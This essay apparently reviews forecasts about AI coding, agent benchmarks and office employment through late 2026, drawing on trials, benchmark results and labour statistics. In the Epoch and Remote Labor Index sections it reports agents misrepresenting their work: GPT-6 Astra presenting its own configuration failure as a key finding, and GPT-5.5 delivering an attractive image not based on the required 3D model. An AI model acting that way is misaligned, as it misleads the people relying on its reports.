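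Amodei's second deadline was March 2026, when he had said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code. Two months after that deadline, by Anthropic's own count, up to a fifth of its merged lines were still not written by Claude, so the company had not reached that level. Amodei was right about the programmer's role, though, since Anthropic's engineers were by then mostly directing and reviewing Claude's work.

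### Zuckerberg's forecast for Meta

In April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a prediction that was easier to meet. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI projects, and added, "I don't mean autocomplete." This required AI to write just over half the code, applied only to a few teams at one company, and had until October 2026 to come true.

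Only Meta can count the code in those projects, but judging by a competitor's figures, the forecast probably came true. AI's share of Anthropic's code passed 50% around October 2025 and 80% by May 2026. Anyone could buy coding agents in that period, so it would be surprising if Meta's AI teams had not passed 50% by the deadline.

### Why the share of lines says little about productivity

The amount of code isn't fixed. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, and then gets an agent that adds 900 lines of tests, charts and small tools. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer still writes as much as before. The extra lines may be useful, but nobody thought they were worth writing when it took an afternoon.

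AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. One programmer who commented on Greenblatt's post said he had often seen AI add comments, error handling and tests five times as long as the small change they accompanied, though he thought they had some value. Another described finding AI-written code in which three-quarters of the connections a program offered to other software were never used.

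The lines people still write may be the hard ones. An Anthropic employee told another commenter that most of the work happens in the remaining 10%. A third commenter said Claude wrote more than 90% of his lines but mostly acted as "a more heavily automated keyboard", because he directed it closely. He estimated that it did something interesting on its own perhaps 10% of the time.

Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job and, as with AI research, the parts that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Some may even take longer than before. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much of the code.

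For these reasons, Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that even if AI really did write 90% of Anthropic's code, it would make the company's engineers less than twice as fast. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Counting lines can also miss real gains. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No one would have spent that long on it, so the fixes improved the company's software but didn't save it four years of work. Daring Fireball made a similar point about apps and services that people build with AI and would otherwise never have started.

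### METR's first trial found a slowdown

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI makes software developers faster. Sixteen experienced developers working on open-source projects listed 246 real tasks from those projects, most of them small enough to finish in an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

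The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown made headlines just as Amodei's six months were running out, and sceptics have cited it ever since. METR (2025) suspected that the slowdown might not hold in general, and thought the trial showed much more reliably that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. The trial tested early-2025 tools with developers who already knew their projects extremely well, which is about the least promising situation for an AI assistant.

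### The second trial lost its control group

METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The table converts changes in task time into uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's work. A task that takes 18% less time takes 0.82 times as long, so the uplift is 1/0.82, or about 1.2x.

| Group | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
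|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
| 10 of the original developers | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.2x |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

Both later intervals include the possibility of no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% figure as a finding that AI now boosts productivity. METR considered the new data unreliable and thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

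Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, which the study required for half their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

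For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take five hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The whole list takes 65 hours by hand and 47 with AI, an uplift of about 1.4x. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the study, the measured uplift is 1x, or no speedup.

The data offer some evidence of this. Among the tasks developers submitted, AI sped up work by about 12% on those they expected it to shorten by at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. The speed-up would presumably have been larger still on the tasks they withheld.

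Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

### Why Anthropic's staff report 4x

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then an internal model, as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. In surveys seven months earlier, staff had estimated an uplift of about 1.25x on coding.

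Some of the difference from METR's results must be error. The first trial showed that experienced programmers can believe they are faster when they are slower. Anthropic cited METR's work when it said the true uplift in March was probably somewhat below 4x. Employees also have to imagine how a month without AI would have gone, which gets harder the longer it has been since they worked without it. They may also be biased toward a product their company sells.

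The two sources also measured different things, since METR timed individual tasks and Anthropic asked about total output. If a developer hands three tasks to three agents at the same time, and each takes the usual two hours, a trial that timed each task from start to finish would find no speedup, even though the developer gets three times as much done. As more people work this way, timing single tasks will miss more of the benefit.

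The people and tools differed too. METR's second trial used the AI of late 2025 and put off some of the keenest AI users. Anthropic's staff had a stronger, unreleased model, worked alongside the people who had built it, and were rewarded for learning to use it well. An uplift of 1.2x for one group would be consistent with 2x or 3x for the other.

The rise in the survey figures is more informative than their level. The figures went from 1.25x to 4x, so the gain over working without AI grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If employees had exaggerated the gain by a factor of three both times, the true uplift would have gone from about 1.08x to 2x, and the gain would still have grown twelvefold. Exaggeration could explain the whole rise only if it grew too, which is possible because a new model creates excitement, but it would have had to grow very fast.

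Another survey, by METR (2026), asked separately how much AI increased people's speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. Asking about value avoids counting throwaway lines of code as equal to important ones, but METR warns that respondents have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities.

METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, so that developers will accept working without AI for a while. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of the AI enthusiasts would probably refuse to join.

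## Can AI agents do complex professional work from start to finish?

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. On the loose reading set out earlier, this barely came true in 2025, and mostly in software. On the strict reading, it was false then and was still false in early December 2026. Agents can now finish many tasks that would take a professional hours, but in most fields, an employer who gave an agent a whole job would still have to correct much of the work.

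### Did agents join the workforce?

In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled a prediction that OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, made soon after Altman's post. Weil said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. An agent could run all these errands without doing anyone's job. News reports made Altman's claim sound more certain than it was. VentureBeat (2025) quoted his sentence in full, but its subheading changed "may" to "will", and NDTV made the same change.

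Companies could buy agents throughout 2025. In January, OpenAI released one that operated a web browser, and Anthropic released Claude Code in February. The loose version of the forecast needed only a handful of companies, which could include AI companies, to give agents regular work that staff used to do and to credibly report more output. Anthropic met the first condition, since by October AI was writing about half of the code the company merged. The evidence of more output is weaker. Anthropic's staff thought AI was making them more productive, but METR's first trial had shown that programmers can be wrong about this.

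The combined annualised revenue of the leading AI companies (roughly, the latest month's revenue times twelve) grew from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast in a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected very fast AI progress, had been $16 billion. However, much of that revenue came from chatbots, so it is weak evidence about agents. The loose version of the prediction probably came true in 2025, but sceptics could fairly ask for better evidence of output.

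The strict version required agents to do whole jobs for months, with a person only approving or observing, at many companies in several industries outside AI. Agents clearly did not meet that standard in 2025. That October, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the real freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index.

By the end of 2026 the loose version was no longer in doubt. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and agents had spread well beyond AI companies. *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) reported a survey in which large companies said they let agents change their code and live systems but could not trace what the agents did or stop them quickly. Palo Alto Networks ran the survey and sells security products, so it benefits from both findings.

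An agent that nobody can trace does not necessarily meet the strict version's condition that people only approve or observe. Poor supervision doesn't show that an agent can work without supervision, and changing code is only part of a job. Even at Anthropic, the company where agents have gone furthest, engineers still direct Claude's work as well as approve it. That falls short of the strict version, so it is very unlikely that many companies in other industries meet it.

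### Four tests of professional work

Adoption figures show that companies use agents, but not how well the agents do the work. Researchers have tried to measure that by giving agents professional tasks and grading the results.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks. Other professionals then compared the AI's work, such as a legal brief or a slide deck, with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. Each task comes with instructions and the necessary files, so the model doesn't have to work out what a client wants.

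The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied the projects, which were worth more than $144,000 in total, and that the median project took a person 11.5 hours. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and in another, a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

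The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% (6 projects) in October 2025 to 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's. Some of the increase came from a better set-up. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, a second agent to criticise its work, and a $150 budget, compared with $50 for most models. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best current model's rate is probably higher.

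TheAgentCompany is a simulated software firm that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere built in 2024. Agents get 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and human resources, and can message colleagues simulated by language models. Scoring is mostly automatic and gives credit for each stage of a task. The best agent at first completed 24% of the tasks, and the best in 2025 completed 30%.

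Those agents are now badly out of date, but newer agents tested in simulated companies also finish only part of the work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes more than 600 office tasks, each set in a tiny company with its own inboxes, spreadsheets and customer records. The grader scores only the data an agent leaves behind, not what the agent reports. On the human resources tasks, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 43%. Zapier sells software for automating this kind of work, so it has no incentive to make agents look useless.

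Another simulation, ORGWorld, tests agents on nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). That is impressive for one day, but if each day's result were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week only about 16% of the time.

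OSWorld tests a more basic skill, using a computer. Its 361 tasks include adding page numbers to a document and duplicating slides. The best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, beating the 60% that the median forecaster had expected in the survey Epoch AI analysed. That put agents level with the people originally tested on OSWorld, who scored about 72%.

A successor, OSWorld 2.0, has much longer tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. (Astra's score matches the 2025 record on the older test by coincidence.) OpenAI now offers Astra for filling out online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars, so the errands Weil described in 2025 are now an ordinary product feature.

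| Test | Tasks | Who grades | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Deliverables from 44 occupations | Professionals, who don't know which is the AI's | 48% won or tied (September 2025) | 83% (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects | Human evaluators | 2.5% acceptable (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 tasks in a simulated firm | Mostly automatic checks | 24% completed (late 2024) | 30% (2025) |
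| OSWorld | 361 simple computer tasks | Automatic checks | 24.5% completed (start of 2025) | 72.6% (end of 2025) |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure how often people consider the AI's work as good as a professional's, but the result is 83% on GDPval and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. The main reason is probably that they test different kinds of work. Most GDPval deliverables are documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which more often involve 3D models, video and sound, so an agent has to operate graphical software and assess images and audio. GDPval is therefore more relevant to an accountancy firm, and the Remote Labor Index to an animation studio.

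Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. They argue that many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models, so a test of those models should cover the fields where AI will matter most. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the strongest models but a worse way to grade Altman's forecast, which was about companies in general. Leaving out the fields where AI has least effect would make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

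### Epoch AI tried to automate its own work

Epoch AI's researchers know what good work at Epoch looks like, which gives them an advantage over people who design tests for someone else's profession. One of them, Anson Ho, made an early attempt to have the best available agents do his job. His method, described in a post for Epoch AI, was to choose tasks that people regularly do, see how well AI does them, and repeat as the models improve. The agents failed every task, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

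The organisation then expanded the idea in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no help from people. Staff graded the output against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average score of 65%.

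The failures often came from poor judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' responses, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but produced a chart with too much information. An Epoch designer who did the same task made a clean, simple one.

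In November, Hong published results for newer models, again graded by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models met the standard Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

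Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so the 17-point difference could not have been predicted from the index. Rankings can also differ between tests of realistic work, since GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the benchmark by Kan and colleagues. A company choosing an agent would learn more from trying both on its own work than from any ranking.

A model can average 82% without passing a single task if it misses at least one requirement on each. Suppose each task has ten requirements and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently. It would meet all ten on only 14% of tasks, and at 65% it would meet all ten on about 1%. The remaining requirements may also be the hardest, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into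 workable experiments.

Epoch's test is strict, and many employees would also fail if they had one attempt, no chance to ask questions and no comments on a draft. The tasks are few and come from one small organisation, and the graders were judging possible replacements for themselves. Still, the examples of bad work are specific enough for readers to judge, and a report whose main finding was the author's own mistake would be unacceptable to anyone who had commissioned it. Epoch also recognised when a model did well. It removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

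### Twenty steps at 98%

As Karpathy's argument about reliability implies, part of the gap between good test scores and finished jobs is simple arithmetic. Imagine an agent that prepares a company's monthly accounts in twenty steps, from downloading the bank statements to sending the summary, and gets each step right 98% of the time. If one mistake spoils the accounts and mistakes are independent, the chance that all twenty steps are right is

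0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

This agent would score 98% on a test of the separate steps, but the finance director would still get wrong accounts about one month in three. To deliver correct accounts 95% of the time, the agent would have to cut its error rate on each step from 2% to about 0.25%.

Results on the Remote Labor Index don't fit this model, under which longer projects should fail more often because they contain more steps. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a person, and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The agents could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours.

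Accumulating mistakes therefore can't be the main reason agents fail at freelance work. Agents mostly fail because a project needs a skill they lack, and they would also fail at a shorter project that needed the same skill. The twenty-step example better fits office routines such as accounts, where an agent can do each step but struggles to get them all right. In METR's software tasks, success does fall with length, which is why time horizons are a useful measure there.

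### What checking and retrying change

The arithmetic looks much better if the agent notices its mistakes. Suppose it checks each step, the check catches a share c of the errors and never rejects correct work, and the agent repeats a step until the check passes. The chance that a step ends up right is then

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.02 × (1 − c))

and raising that to the twentieth power gives the chance for the whole job.

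| Checking | Chance that the whole job is right |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Each check catches half of the errors | 82% |
| Each check catches nine in ten | 96% |
| No checks along the way, but a perfect check at the end and up to three full attempts | 96% |

A fairly good way to check an agent's work can therefore help as much as a large improvement in the model. This helps explain why agents have advanced furthest in programming, where mistakes are easiest to check for.

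Checks are much weaker where quality is a matter of judgment. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work, so it added a separate critic agent that reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, which improved the results. But when the centre built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. The centre had tuned the judge to match human decisions on older models. The judge overrated both of the newer models it was tested on, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order.

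One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that was not based on it. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right program and looking around, and agents are still bad at that. An AI judge tends to miss the mistakes that an AI worker is most likely to make, so its checks are less independent than assumed in the table.

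Retrying also works only if the failures are partly random. An agent that fails because it misunderstood the brief may well misunderstand it again. GPT-6 Astra's experiment at Epoch would have passed many checks, because the model could have counted and plotted the results correctly. To catch the mistake, someone had to ask why more than a fifth of the runs had returned nothing.

A company can pay people to do the checking instead. If a person has to redo the agent's failures from scratch, the agent saves time only if its success rate is higher than the checking time as a fraction of the time a person would need to do the work. At a success rate of 15.8%, checking the median freelance project, which takes 11.5 hours, would have to take less than about 1 hour 50 minutes. At 67%, checking could take almost eight hours and still be worthwhile. Agents can be useful at lower success rates if people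 can repair their failures instead of starting again.

Computing costs could also exceed the value of the work. The freelance projects were worth about $600 each on average. If Fable 5 used its full budget of $150 on every project, it would spend about $950 for each one that a client would accept, not counting the cost of checking the work. It usually spent less than the limit, though, and the comparison may not hold for long because prices for a given level of ability tend to fall.

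### Where the gap is small

Agents do much better on some other tests of professional work. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, they use real documents and office software to attempt investment banking, corporate law and management consulting tasks that would take a professional several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points. The industry's predictions are usually about well-paid office professions like these. Mercor's main business is supplying AI companies with experts and training data, so developers may well have trained their models on very similar work.

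Software engineers report the smallest gap. After using more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) on practical tasks, reviewers at Latent Space called GPT-6 Astra one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers. These reviewers were early testers with unusual skill at directing agents, but their verdict is consistent with how much code AI now writes at the leading companies.

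Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He wrote that its remaining weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors. If he is right, employers may find it harder to predict which tasks an agent will get wrong, even as it gets fewer of them wrong. He also pointed out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. For example, an AI agent could do all of an estate agent's paperwork but could not show buyers around a house.

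## Have office jobs disappeared on the schedule predicted?

Office jobs have not disappeared in large numbers so far. In May 2025 Amodei warned that US unemployment could reach 10% to 20%, and in November 2026 it was 4.0%. However, the deadlines for most of the predictions about office work are still months or years away, and companies seem to be hiring fewer young people in the occupations that AI affects most.

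### Abilities, tasks and jobs

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years, according to Axios' summary. That window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The word "could" leaves the probability open.

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He also said that most of the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. These claims were about tasks, and a lawyer whose tasks are mostly automated may still have a job, but Fortune (2026) wrote that law and business graduates had 18 months before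 they were "out of luck".

The table adds other predictions, several of them from jessicata's list.

| Who and when | Prediction | About | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others will "probably" have an AI that is "a sort of mid-level engineer" | Ability | End of 2025 |
| kimmonismus, an online AI commentator, 2025 | Given six more months, the agent Manus will replace half of all white-collar jobs | Employment | End of 2025 |
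| Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, 2026 | New graduates "could" face their highest unemployment in years | Employment | Summer 2026 |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, 2025 | AI will "probably" be able to do any screen-based job better, faster and more cheaply | Ability | End of 2026 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Most white-collar computer tasks "fully automated" | Tasks | February to August 2027 |
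| Sholto Douglas, 2025 | Models capable of automating any white-collar job | Ability | 2027 to 2028, or the end of the decade |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment at 10% to 20% | Employment | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Altman, 2025 | Customer support jobs "totally gone" | Employment | None |

Douglas has two deadlines because he used "near guaranteed" twice in one sentence, once for 2027 to 2028 and once for the end of the decade.

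Some employers have announced that AI was replacing their staff, then partly changed their minds. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, which still handled most routine enquiries.

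### Unemployment is still low

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. For graduates aged 25 and over it was 2.4%, down from 2.9%. About 10 million more people would have to be unemployed for the overall rate to reach 10%, which has happened only three times since the Second World War. Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would by itself add that many only if there were 20 million such jobs to begin with and nobody who lost one found another. Amodei's predictions about entry-level jobs and about unemployment should therefore be judged separately.

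The fall in unemployment makes the job market look healthier than it is. The labour force shrank by about a million over the year, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, noted that unemployment fell in November because people left the labour force. If the share of adults in the labour force had stayed at 62.5% instead of slipping to 61.8%, and all the extra people were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 5.1%, roughly half the low end of Amodei's range.

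Recent graduates are worse off than other workers. Unemployment among those aged 22 to 27 was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, and 42.5% of those with jobs were in occupations that don't usually require a degree, according to New York Fed figures in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). Their unemployment rate was 3.6% in March 2019 and 5.6% in March 2026.

Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than the average worker. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dates the reversal to early 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started it. Unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. AI could still have made the problem worse.

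### The young people companies didn't hire

The best evidence that AI has affected jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks were to language models, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

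Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore ended up below where they would have been if they had kept pace, by

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

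The shortfall by the same measure had been 15% in July 2025. Employment grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed groups.

Firms hired fewer young people rather than pushing more of them out, which is easy to miss because they don't announce jobs they never open. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

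Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap remains if they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work or for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates. But it halves when they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. Before this adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth; after it, the relative fall is 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

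This may mean that something has hurt young graduates in general, and that AI appears responsible because graduates tend to work in exposed occupations. But AI could also be hurting graduates because of their education, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The researchers found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which a problem affecting only graduates can't explain.

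Another reason for caution is that exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, though that gap had closed by November 2022. The later gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' summary of their results, says they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. AI probably caused some of it, because the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked and varies with how people use AI.

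A second study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), found no effect on unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either. The study used a national household survey, which covers too few young people in each occupation to rule out a modest effect.

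Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude. This is compatible with the payroll study because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never got a first job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or paralegal. Others take work in a different field or go back to university. McCrory noted that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened, and Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggested that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring.

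### Call centres shrink while the Philippines grows

Customer support should be among the first jobs to disappear, because much of the work is already text or speech and follows a script. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) starts from Altman's remark that customer support would be "totally gone".

Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. This looks like a real change of direction, but at a decline of about 2% a year, the jobs would take decades to disappear.

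Employment is still growing in the Philippines, where foreign companies send much of this work. The contact centre sector there had reached 1.68 million workers by June 2026, according to *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026). *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025.

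Both trends can be true if companies are closing call centres in expensive countries and moving some of the work to cheaper ones. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, went further and said AI was "fueling" the outsourcing industry's expansion (quoted in Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). But *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that revenue is still rising while employment growth slows. One would expect this if AI were helping each worker handle more enquiries, and it could come before a fall in employment.

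### Productivity and labour's share of income

If AI were already doing a large part of America's office work, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

However, workers' share of income has fallen. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. Replacing staff with software would lower this share, but so would large profits at the companies that sell chips and computing power, even if nobody lost a job.

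### Why a job can outlast its tasks

An agent that can do a task may still cost too much, as could happen with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Someone also has to check the result, and a client or regulator may require a qualified person to take responsibility for a tax return or legal opinion. McCrory found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database for which Claude handled every task.

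Companies also have to reorganise to use agents. An insurer that wants agents to settle claims must connect them to old computer systems, decide which claims they may pay, and work out who is responsible for mistakes. It may reorganise gradually by not replacing people who leave, which fits the fall in hiring.

Even a company that manages all this may not need fewer people. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it. Suppose AI takes over a share a of the work in each contract or report at no cost, and the price falls in proportion to the human work that remains. Employment, as a multiple of its earlier level, is then

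(1 − a)^(1 − e)

where e is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles sales.

| Elasticity of demand | AI does 50% of the work | AI does 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% fewer jobs | 68% fewer jobs |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 41% more jobs | About three times as many jobs |

Amodei described the middle row in May 2026, when he said if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and they become about ten times as productive. This was a big shift from his warning a year earlier, although in June he again said lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

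Lower prices won't raise demand equally for all kinds of work. A company that can get software for a tenth of the price may order far more of it, but it still needs only one set of annual accounts. New demand also takes time to appear. Lichtenberg points out that this delay is a problem if, as Amodei believes, AI is moving faster than any earlier general-purpose technology, because people could lose their jobs well before the extra demand creates new ones.

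### Does diffusion take decades?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, the adoption of those products, and the changes organisations make to benefit from them. The last stages can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories, for example, were slow to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors.

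"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI spreads slowly through workplaces, and its argument is strongest where mistakes do serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A company can learn about such failures only by using a system carefully and for some time, and a more capable model doesn't remove that need. The paper also warns against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. By late 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

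AI has spread much faster than electricity did. It runs on computers that offices already own, and an agent can often use the same programs as the staff. According to Todd, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters in a survey had expected 4%. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026.

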